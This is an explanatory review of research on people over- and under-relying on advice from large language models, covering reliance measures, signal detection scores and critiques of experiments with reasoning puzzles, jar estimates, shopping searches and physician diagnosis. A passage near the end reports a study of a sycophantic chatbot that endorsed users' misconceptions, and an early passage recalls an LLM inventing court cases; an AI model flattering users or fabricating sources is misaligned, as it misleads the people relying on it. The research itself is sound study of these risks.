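# Wrong reliance on AI advice and users' poor awareness of it

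## What counts as relying wrongly on AI advice?

In psychology and computer science, reliance means acting on an AI's output, for example by changing one's answer to match it. People now routinely ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about health, law, code and personal decisions, and some of the answers are wrong. Wrong reliance includes both over-reliance, which is following advice when doing so worsens the result or fails to improve it, and under-reliance, which is not following advice that would have improved the result. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it helps and keeping one's own answer when it does not.

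*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example of over-reliance. In 2023, lawyers submitted a court brief that cited six cases, not knowing that an LLM had made them up.

Under-reliance makes fewer headlines, since good advice that somebody ignored usually leaves no trace. It does show up when someone goes back through the records. In a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 "red alerts", which an LLM raised when it judged a clinician's notes to be incorrect or harmful. The panel rated 918 of the LLM's outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians did not follow 232 of them. Only 82 outputs fell short of the panel's two good ratings, so even if clinicians had turned down every one of those, they must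 also have turned down at least 150 that the panel thought sound. (Sound advice is not always better than what the clinician had in mind. But the panel also judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified.)

### Reliance is not trust

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an AI will be right or helpful, while reliance is a behaviour that an observer can see and count. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller and means to use it but has no time to engage it. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust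 the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

How much people say they rely on AI is only loosely related to how much they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores for reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people rely on the system appropriately, because a person who trusts it completely and follows everything it recommends will follow its mistakes as well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and concluded, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether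 people rely on AI appropriately.

The two errors are older than LLMs. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation "disuse", and they traced much disuse to false alarms. Lee and See adopted both terms and gave examples. In their example of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

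People can accept or reject each piece of AI advice separately, whereas relying on a ship's autopilot is mostly a matter of leaving it on or switching it off. Schemmer and colleagues point out that judging reliance case by case only makes sense if the AI's errors have some pattern that people can spot. If the errors were purely random, the best policy would be to follow whichever of the person or the AI does better on average. Most studies still judge reliance by outcome, so they count following wrong advice as over-reliance even when it was a reasonable bet.

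### The answer-advice-answer design and its four outcomes

To tell whether advice changed a person's answer, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered without it. Researchers usually use an answer-advice-answer design, borrowed from older work on how people use advice from other people. Schemmer and colleagues ran it with hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. Participants read a review, classified it and rated their confidence. Then they saw the AI's classification and could change both their answer and their rating. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a design of this kind.

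When a person's first answer differs from the advice, their choice between the two can end in four ways. The abbreviations below come from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment on reliance and confidence with LLM advice. P stands for positive, N for negative, L for relying on the LLM, and S for relying on oneself.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
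|---|---|---|
| **Helpful advice** (would improve the answer) | PL: correct reliance on the AI | NS: under-reliance |
| **Harmful advice** (would worsen the answer or fail to improve it) | NL: over-reliance | PS: correct self-reliance |

Advice is "helpful" or "harmful" relative to the person's first answer. Suppose a jar holds 856 jellybeans and the AI suggests 700. Moving towards 700 improves a first guess of 400, even though 700 is wrong, but worsens a first guess of 800. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so if the person picks B, the AI recommends C and the correct answer is D, Bo and colleagues count the advice as harmful because switching gains nothing. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, counting only those where either the person or the AI was right at the start. The two definitions coincide when there are two options, genuine or fake, but not when there are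 five, so rates from the two kinds of study are not quite comparable.

Both teams leave out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. If the person thinks a review is fake, the AI calls it fake and the final answer is fake, researchers can't tell from the data whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Occasionally someone whose first answer matched the advice then switches to a different answer, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this is a reliance decision, since the person has abandoned both their own opinion and the AI's.

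Counting cases where the person already agreed with the AI can badly distort a measure of reliance. In an invented example, the AI is right on 80 questions. The person already has the right answer to 60 of them and switches to the AI's answer on 5 of the other 20. The person ends up agreeing with the AI on 65 of the 80 questions, or 81%, which looks like healthy reliance. But they took the AI's advice on only 25% of the questions where it could have made a difference. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses the looser measure, which would give 81%.

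The strict measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found disagreement in only about a third of cases across ten datasets on tasks such as medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. The excluded cases include those where the person and the AI make the same mistake, and the AI's agreement may discourage a doubtful person from checking again. An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, includes these cases because it counts every final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another 10 studies used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

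### From outcomes to scores

Schemmer and colleagues turned the outcomes into two rates. In Bo and colleagues' notation:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{PL}{PL+NS} \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{PS}{PS+NL}$$

Relative AI reliance is the share of helpful advice that people follow, so a low value means under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of harmful advice that they resist, and a low value there means over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues kept the two as a pair, a point on a square whose ideal corner is (1, 1). Bo and colleagues also combined them into a single number, the appropriate reliance ratio:

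$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{relative AI reliance}}{1-\text{relative self-reliance}}$$

The denominator is the share of harmful advice that people follow. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and harmful advice equally often, and a ratio above 1 means they follow good advice more often.

In an invented example, a person disagrees with an AI 100 times. In 40 of these cases the advice is helpful, and the person follows it 30 times. In the other 60 it is harmful, and the person resists it 24 times and follows it 36 times. Relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 24/60 = 0.40. The ratio of the rate of following helpful advice to the rate of following harmful advice is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25.

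A more stubborn person who sees the same 100 pieces of advice might follow 4 of the 40 helpful ones and 1 of the 60 harmful ones. The ratio is then 0.10/0.017 = 6, nearly five times as high, even though this person missed 36 of 40 chances to improve. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes when someone follows so little harmful advice. Following 2 harmful pieces instead of 1 would lower it from 6 to 3, and following none would require division by zero.

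Refusing nearly everything was a reasonable policy here, because most of the advice was harmful. The stubborn person made 63 correct decisions out of 100, while the first person made 54. But suppose 90 of the 100 pieces of advice had been helpful and both people had kept to their habits. The first would have made about 72 correct decisions and the stubborn one about 19, yet both ratios would have stayed the same. Anyone who sees a ratio without knowing the two rates behind it and how good the advice was can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

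The underlying trouble is that one number has to stand for two things: how willing people are to follow advice in general, and how well they tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues separate these with signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Write $H$ for the share of helpful advice that a person follows and $F$ for the share of harmful advice. The usual formulas, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people checking AI-assisted work for errors, are

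$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the ability to tell good advice from bad. The criterion, $c$, is the general reluctance to follow. The first person in the example has a $d'$ of about 0.42 and a $c$ of −0.46, which means a readiness to follow. The stubborn person has a $d'$ of 0.85 and a $c$ of 1.70. So the stubborn person does seem to tell good advice from bad somewhat better, though nothing like five times better, and the huge reluctance is now in plain view. (Rates of exactly 0 or 1 still make the formula blow up. The common repair is to add one half to each count.)

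*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes much the same distinction in terms of payoffs. It divides people's losses into those caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall and those caused by failing to tell the situations apart.

Among Schemmer and colleagues' participants who saw the AI's verdict without any explanation, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance 30%. These participants therefore followed 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, a ratio of about 1.05. That pattern fits better with people mostly keeping their first answer, whatever the AI advised, than with the researchers' view that the 72% was a sign people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. A rise in the overall share of appropriate decisions can be misread too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI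 advice raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no sign that participants had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

### When the answer is a number, or a page of text

For numerical estimates, following is a matter of degree. The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

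$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 400, hears 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Zero means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the movement is then divided by a very small number. One of Bo and colleagues' participants guessed 600, received the advice 544 and answered 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. The researchers excluded all values above 5 or below −5. Weight of advice also measures only influence, so a weight of 0.9 can be good or bad depending on the quality of the advice. To sort estimates into the four outcomes, a researcher still has to check whether the advice was better than the first guess and choose how much movement counts as following it.

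Most of what people get from an LLM is free-form text rather than a number or an option on a list. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these measures fit such use poorly, because a conversation has no single moment of decision, an answer can be partly right, and advice on a relationship or a career may have no correct answer to grade against. Clinical records show the problem even where right and wrong are fairly clear. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found 115 LLM responses to clinicians in African primary care that contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. A table with four boxes has no category for partial adoption.

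### What a user might know about their own reliance

Noticing when one's reliance on AI advice goes wrong is a form of metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking. Researchers usually study metacognition by asking people how confident they are, and confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Discrimination is being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer ten questions and get six right. Ann reports 60% confidence every time, so her calibration is perfect, but she has no discrimination and can't use her ratings to decide which answers to recheck. Ben reports 95% confidence on his six right answers and 85% on his four wrong ones. He is badly overconfident, averaging 91% confidence with only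 60% of his answers right, but his discrimination is perfect because he rates every right answer above every wrong one. He could find his errors by rechecking the answers he feels least sure of, but he may not realize that 85% is low for him.

Lee and See drew a similar distinction for trust in machines. They used "calibration" for trust that matches what the machine can do, and "resolution" for trust that rises and falls with the machine's capability. Confidence in one's own answer is different from both. A person can know roughly how good a chatbot is in general but have no idea whether the answer they just copied from it is right.

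A user might know at least three things, and can know one without knowing the others: whether the final answer is right, whether they were right to follow or refuse the advice in this case, and how much they rely on the AI. In the earlier example, the correct answer is D, the person picks B, and the AI recommends C. A person who stays with B has handled the advice correctly, since switching would have gained nothing, but still has the wrong answer. The third kind of knowledge, awareness of reliance, means knowing how often one uses the AI's output and how far it changed one's judgment. Someone might judge the correctness of twenty answers perfectly but remember switching to the AI's answer only five times when they had switched twelve times.

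Each of these needs its own test. For answers, researchers compare people's confidence with whether they were correct. For single decisions, they would have to ask people whether following or refusing the advice was right and compare the replies with the four outcomes. For awareness of reliance, they need to ask people to estimate how often they switched, or how far they moved, and compare the estimates with the log. Bo and colleagues ran the first kind of test, asking participants how confident they were in each answer before and after the advice. They concluded that "users are not calibrated to be aware of their behaviour", which may well be true, but they had not asked participants about their behaviour.

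## What did the experiment that tested both reliance and confidence find?

Bo and colleagues tested whether changing how an LLM presents its advice helps people rely on it appropriately, and whether people's confidence reflects how well they do so. They preregistered the experiment by posting the design and analysis plan online before running it. They recruited 400 crowdworkers in the United States, excluded three who failed attention checks, and paid $1.28 for about ten minutes' work, plus up to 26 cents for correct answers. About half the participants used AI chatbots daily or weekly, and 30% used them rarely or never.

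Each participant answered four questions, first alone and then again after seeing advice. Two were logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In one of these, participants had to choose from five options the best explanation for why cyclists who choose to wear helmets have fewer collisions, yet making helmets compulsory does not reduce collisions. The answer was that only very careful riders wear helmets when the law does not require it. For the other two questions, participants saw a glass jar of chickpeas and one of jellybeans, and estimated how many each held.

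The advice came from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, but the researchers controlled its quality, so the results are weak evidence of how good GPT-4o was. On the reasoning questions, they aimed to give right and wrong advice equally often. On the jars, they used five levels of advice, from far too low to far too high. They prepared all the advice beforehand, so participants could not ask follow-up questions, and they asked participants not to look anything up.

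They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the advice:

- Plain advice, the control, recommended an answer and explained it.
- The disclaimer version added a sentence reminding users to verify the information, since the LLM might not know their full context.
- The highlighting version coloured words the model had been unsure of when it generated them: red below a probability of about 37%, pink between 37% and 61%.
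- The withheld-answer version left the last step to the user. On the reasoning questions it argued for an option without stating it. On the jars it stopped before the final calculation, such as dividing the volume of the jar by the volume of one chickpea.

This kind of highlighting marks places where the model might easily have chosen another word, but the model isn't always wrong there. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the method is naive and that earlier work found that the likelihood of people editing a word was a better signal.

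### Reliance on the reasoning questions

The reasoning questions were very hard for these participants. Across all four conditions, 36.0% of their first answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. After the advice, 46.1% were right. Accuracy would have reached 62.1% if participants had settled on the right answer whenever either they or the LLM had given it.

People did about as well by deciding case by case whether to follow the advice as they would have by copying it every time. Copying would have scored 50% if half of the advice was right, as the researchers intended. The published figures fit better with about 40%. If half the advice had been right, people's first answers should have matched right advice on about 18% of questions, but the researchers dropped only 12.9% of answers for matching any advice, right or wrong. The comparison holds with either figure.

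In the control group, people followed 66% of the helpful advice (a relative AI reliance of 0.66) and rejected 44% of the harmful advice (a relative self-reliance of 0.44). They made the wrong choice in nearly half of their disagreements with the LLM. The p-values below compare each intervention with plain advice.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
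| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 (p = .2) | 0.56 (p = .05) | 1.62 (p = .04) |
| Highlighting | 0.52 (p = .1) | 0.62 (p = .01) | 1.35 (p = .2) |
| Withheld answer | 0.58 (p = .2) | 0.63 (p = .002) | 1.54 (p = .09) |

Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly. Bo and colleagues credit it with reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. Both rates fell, but neither drop was significant on its own. Withholding the answer and highlighting both clearly helped people resist harmful advice. People in those groups also followed less of the helpful advice, though these drops could be due to chance.

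The ratio reflects both willingness to follow advice and the ability to tell good advice from bad. Sensitivity ($d'$), which measures only that ability, can be calculated from the same rates. It is about 0.26 for plain advice, 0.36 with highlighting, 0.53 with the answer withheld and 0.70 with the disclaimer. On these figures, highlighting mostly made people less willing to follow any advice, while the disclaimer seems to have made them better at judging it.

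That would be a remarkable effect for one generic sentence, and the evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared three interventions with the control on three measures, once for the reasoning questions and three times for the jars, which makes 36 tests. As preregistered, they did not correct for the number of tests, and they say a correction might change which results are significant. Twelve of the tests concerned the ratio. Even if no intervention had any effect, about one test in twenty would be significant, so a single p of .04 among twelve is close to what chance would produce. The evidence that withholding the answer affected self-reliance is much stronger (p = .002). However, the researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of about 0.4 in the ratio, so they could easily have missed smaller benefits.

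There were also only two reasoning questions. Whatever the disclaimer did, it may have done it for helmets and one other puzzle.

### Reliance on the jar estimates

On the jars, advice did not make people more accurate. Their first estimates missed the true number by 45.7% on average and their final estimates by 47.0%. Always choosing the closer of their own estimate and the LLM's would have cut the average miss to 29.0%, and a number in between could have done even better when the two fell on opposite sides of the truth. The advice did reduce a shared bias, as people's estimates went from 20.2% too low on average to 5.6% too low. But this happened because overestimates balanced underestimates, and the typical answer got no closer to the truth.

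The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. People followed the advice in 79.7% of cases when any move above 1% of that distance counted, 60.7% when the move had to exceed half, and 32.7% when it had to exceed 99%. The researchers left out cases where the first estimate was already within about 10% of the advice, since people would probably see the two as the same.

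Each cell below gives relative AI reliance and then relative self-reliance. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice.

| Movement that counts as following | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 0.91 / 0.15 | 0.91 / 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.23 | 0.67* / 0.43* |
| More than 50% | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.55* |
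| More than 99% | 0.47 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.79* | 0.30* / 0.77 | 0.34 / 0.67 |

The choice of threshold affects the measured rate of over-reliance more than any of the interventions does. When people received plain advice, the same answers counted as over-reliance on 85% of the harmful advice under the loosest definition, 61% under the middle one and 32% under the strictest.

No intervention significantly improved the ratio at any threshold. Withholding the answer had the largest effects, but it reduced reliance on both helpful and harmful advice. At the middle threshold, relative AI reliance fell from 0.80 to 0.45, the biggest change in the results, yet the reported p-value is .17. That is hard to reconcile with the much smaller changes that reached significance. Bo and colleagues suspect that many people did not think the final calculation was worth the effort. Some may also have got the sum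 wrong, so they could have been counted as rejecting advice they meant to follow.

Highlighting made people less likely to fully adopt helpful estimates. The disclaimer made them less likely to fully adopt harmful ones, but full adoption of helpful ones also fell, from 47% to 39%, though this drop was not statistically significant. This looks more like general caution than better judgment. The disclaimer's success on the reasoning questions did not carry over to the estimates.

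### Time and ratings

The researchers also compared the time people spent on each question after seeing the advice with the time they had spent answering alone. People spent much less time after seeing the advice on the reasoning questions, but more on the jars, where the advice was longer. Compared with plain advice, the disclaimer added little time, highlighting added significantly more, and withholding the answer added the most, nearly doubling the relative time on the jars. The disclaimer, which added the least time, was the only intervention to improve the ratio, and making people spend longer with the advice did not reliably make them use it better.

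At the end, participants rated on a seven-point scale how accurate and helpful the advice seemed and how much it had increased their confidence. Average ratings were favourable in every condition but highest for plain advice. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate and left people less confident. A company that went by user ratings would keep the plain version, even though participants who saw it showed the lowest self-reliance on the reasoning questions.

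Bo and colleagues expected that the disclaimer might become less effective over time. People tend to stop reading a warning that appears under every answer, and these participants saw the disclaimer only four times. It also told them to verify the advice, although they had agreed not to look anything up during the study.

### Confidence after right and wrong decisions

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, before and after the advice. Bo and colleagues reasoned that people who rely wrongly should at least feel less sure of the result. They therefore compared how confidence changed after right reliance decisions (following helpful advice or resisting harmful advice) with how it changed after wrong ones.

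On the reasoning questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones when all four conditions were pooled (p = .02). When each condition was analyzed separately, the difference was significant only for highlighting (p = .03). On the jars, the only condition with a significant difference was the one in which the advice left out the answer, where confidence rose more after right decisions.

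The researchers then looked only at people who had followed the LLM. On the reasoning questions, people who saw the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence from following harmful advice than from helpful advice (p = .04), as one would hope. With the other two interventions, the difference went the other way but was not significant. On the jars, there were no significant differences. The paper's conclusion that people "generally" gained more confidence when they made the wrong decision is therefore too broad, since it fits only the pooled reasoning data and one of the four conditions behind them.

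Even the pooled result may have little to do with whether people know they are wrong. Confidence tended to rise more when people followed the LLM. Going by the published rates, people followed the LLM in about three quarters of their wrong decisions on the reasoning questions but only about a third of their right ones. The gap is smaller, but still there, if half the advice was right. So if following advice makes people more confident regardless of its quality, confidence will rise more after wrong decisions because more of them involved following. Comparing only people who followed the LLM removes this problem, and the effect then disappears.

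This would still be bad for users, because a confidence boost that comes with both good and bad advice doesn't help them tell the two apart. But it is a different and less alarming problem than feeling most confident when they are wrong.

Another study offers weak evidence that getting advice raises confidence by itself. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, randomly assigned 300 people to plan events with or without AI suggestions, and concluded that the suggestions increased self-confidence. But receiving advice made no overall difference to self-confidence (p = .999), and the conclusion is based on a slightly weaker link between people's confidence before and after the task (p = .042).

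A change in confidence can also mislead where the level of confidence would not. Suppose Carla makes a wild guess, rates her confidence 1 on a five-point scale, then switches to the LLM's wrong answer and rates her confidence 2. Dev answers correctly, rates his confidence 5, resists the LLM's bad advice and stays at 5. Carla's confidence rose after a wrong decision and Dev's did not rise after a right one, so the pair would count as evidence of poor calibration. Yet Carla is very unsure of her wrong answer, while Dev is very sure of his right one and could not have rated his confidence any higher.

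### Was wrong reliance frequent, and were people unaware of it?

Bo and colleagues conclude that wrong reliance is frequent and that users are unaware of it. The first claim is true by their definition, but that includes switches from one wrong answer to another, which did no harm. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases where people give up a correct answer. Bo and colleagues defend their broader definition by arguing that people who work on a question themselves can at least learn from it.

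A rough estimate suggests that much of the over-reliance was people exchanging one wrong answer for another. The gap between 36.0% and 62.1% means that the person was wrong and the LLM was right in about 26% of all cases on the reasoning questions. Averaged over the four conditions, people followed this helpful advice about 62% of the time, which should have raised accuracy by 16 points. Accuracy rose by only 10, so people must have given up right answers for wrong ones in about 6% of cases. Over-reliance as the researchers define it occurred in about 27% of cases. The other 21%, around three quarters of all the over-reliance, would be exchanges of one wrong answer for another. If half of the advice was right, that share falls to about half. These loose estimates suggest that the advice led people to give up right answers much less often than a relative self-reliance of 0.44 seems to imply.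 Many of the exchanges between wrong answers also count as "wrong decisions" in the confidence analysis.

Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the rates. Participants could earn a bonus on both their first and second answers, so some may have hedged by giving two different ones, which would look like reliance on the LLM. Having to answer alone first could have lowered the rates, because it makes people think before they see the advice, and many chatbot users skip that step in ordinary life. Crowdworkers who guessed that the study was about reliance may also have been unusually careful.

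There is much less evidence for the claim about awareness. When people saw the advice, the screen also showed their previous answer, so anyone who switched could see that they were switching. They may not have known whether switching was wise, but the researchers did not ask. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether users notice and check AI errors, and classifies this experiment as a study of reliance that did not examine scepticism or checking. It also warns that confidence ratings are not an adequate substitute for measuring appropriate reliance. Yet the same review describes the experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The experiment did not measure awareness of the warning, and the warning's one notable success was a change in behaviour.

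Bo and colleagues are also concerned that people's literacy in using generative AI will probably lag behind the spread of the tools, but their experiment is a poor test of this too, because it did not measure literacy. The closest measure was how often people used LLMs, which was unrelated to how much they relied on the advice (r = .02 on the reasoning questions and .06 on the jars) or to changes in their confidence. Frequent users rated the advice slightly more highly. These results don't show whether experience helps people rely on AI appropriately, because the analysis looked at how much people relied on the advice and not at how well.

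In a later study, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo and Kazemitabaar tested more directly what users notice. They gave novices a difficult problem-solving task and two chatbots. One was highly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to endorse their misconceptions, and the other tended to correct them. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. Participants nonetheless rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% did not notice the sycophancy. This is much stronger evidence that people can miss a serious fault in the advice they get, although failing to notice a chatbot's sycophancy differs from misjudging how far one has followed its advice.

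## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants followed 56% of the harmful advice when it was shown with nothing added to it, but that figure is based on two reasoning questions. In other experiments, people followed wrong advice from a little over half the time to every time. These rates don't all measure the same thing, because some include people who would have made the same mistake without advice, and some cover only people who chose to ask for it.

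### Trick questions and an optional chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave report three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

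Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. With it, accuracy was 71.0% on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14. (The paper's abstract gives the loss as 15.)

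The 80% rate at which people followed wrong advice overstates the harm, because many of them would have been wrong without it. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. We can roughly estimate the harm by assuming that wrong advice lowered accuracy only when people opened the chat, which they did on 53% of these questions. The 14-point loss over all the questions then means a loss of about 27 points on the ones where they asked. So out of every 100 times that people asked and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, and in about 27 of those they would otherwise have been right.

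People with the chatbot also rated their overall confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people without it. They answered about 51% of questions correctly, counting right and wrong advice together, against 46%, so confidence rose roughly twice as much as accuracy. Confidence did not detectably fall among people who happened to get more wrong advice. These results are much better evidence that access to AI raises confidence than the event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues. Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every question in their third experiment. It averaged 82 with the chatbot available and 78 without, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

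### Surrender and delegation

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person deliberately hands over a defined part of a task and stays in charge of the rest. Someone who uses a calculator to split a restaurant bill is offloading, because they have decided what to divide by what and would notice if a share came out larger than the bill.

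Surrender and offloading differ in what a person is thinking, which the researchers had to infer from the answers. They looked at trials where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people followed the chatbot's answer in 73.2% of these trials, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected its answer and got the question right, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected its answer and were still wrong.

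These labels don't fit the definitions well. A person who works through the bat-and-ball problem, wrongly gets 10 cents and then sees the chatbot agree counts as having surrendered, although they did their own thinking. A person who ignores the chatbot and solves the problem alone counts as offloading, although they delegated nothing. The 73.2% is a good measure of how often people who asked the chatbot ended up with its wrong answer, but a poor measure of how often they stopped thinking.

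In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The experiments did not test this, because they measured participants' confidence but not where participants thought their answers had come from.

Some people were much more likely than others to follow wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow its wrong advice.

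### AI search against ordinary search

Shopping is closer to what many people use chatbots for than solving puzzles built to trick them. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 crowdworkers to pick the better of two SUVs for a delivery business, five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine, and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

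People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four choices, where the model was mostly reliable. For the fifth, the researchers picked a car that the model tended to get wrong because it confused the cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down. On that choice, 93% of the people using the search engine were right, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

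None of the 51 people using the AI tool caught the error. The 24 who chose correctly (47%) had happened to phrase their queries in ways that got accurate information. The other 27 got wrong information and all chose wrongly. None of them tried rephrasing the query or asking again about one of the cars. Most of those who chose wrongly after a single query had pasted in the question from the screen. At the end, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

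GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared, and a current model might not make this mistake. But the 27 people had little chance of spotting the mistake, whichever model made it, because the tool gave them a plausible number and no source. People using the search engine could see the manufacturer's page.

### When other people bear the cost

Wrong advice can also hurt people who never asked for it. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, studied this with a game played for money. A conference abstract, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), describes the design. One player either keeps a sum or gives it to a partner, which triples it. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. Before one of the rounds, the first player gets advice based on the partner's past behaviour, labelled as coming from an expert or from an AI.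 If the partner would have returned half, following advice to keep the money leaves both players poorer.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing the advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, and often left themselves and others worse off. Nobody can be certain what a partner will do, so "wrong" here means that the advice went against the evidence, not that it differed from a known correct answer.

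Other evidence on whether the AI label matters is less clear. Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, used a simplified version of the game and found no difference between advice attributed to ChatGPT and advice attributed to another participant. This is weak evidence, because the study is a bachelor's thesis with 71 participants, nearly all young women, and its own calculation required at least 104. But *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Some of what looks like excessive faith in AI may be ordinary deference to any adviser who sounds competent.

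### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians error-free recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other half. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

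Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for physicians whose recommendations included errors. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. The second group received flawed recommendations on only half of its cases, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

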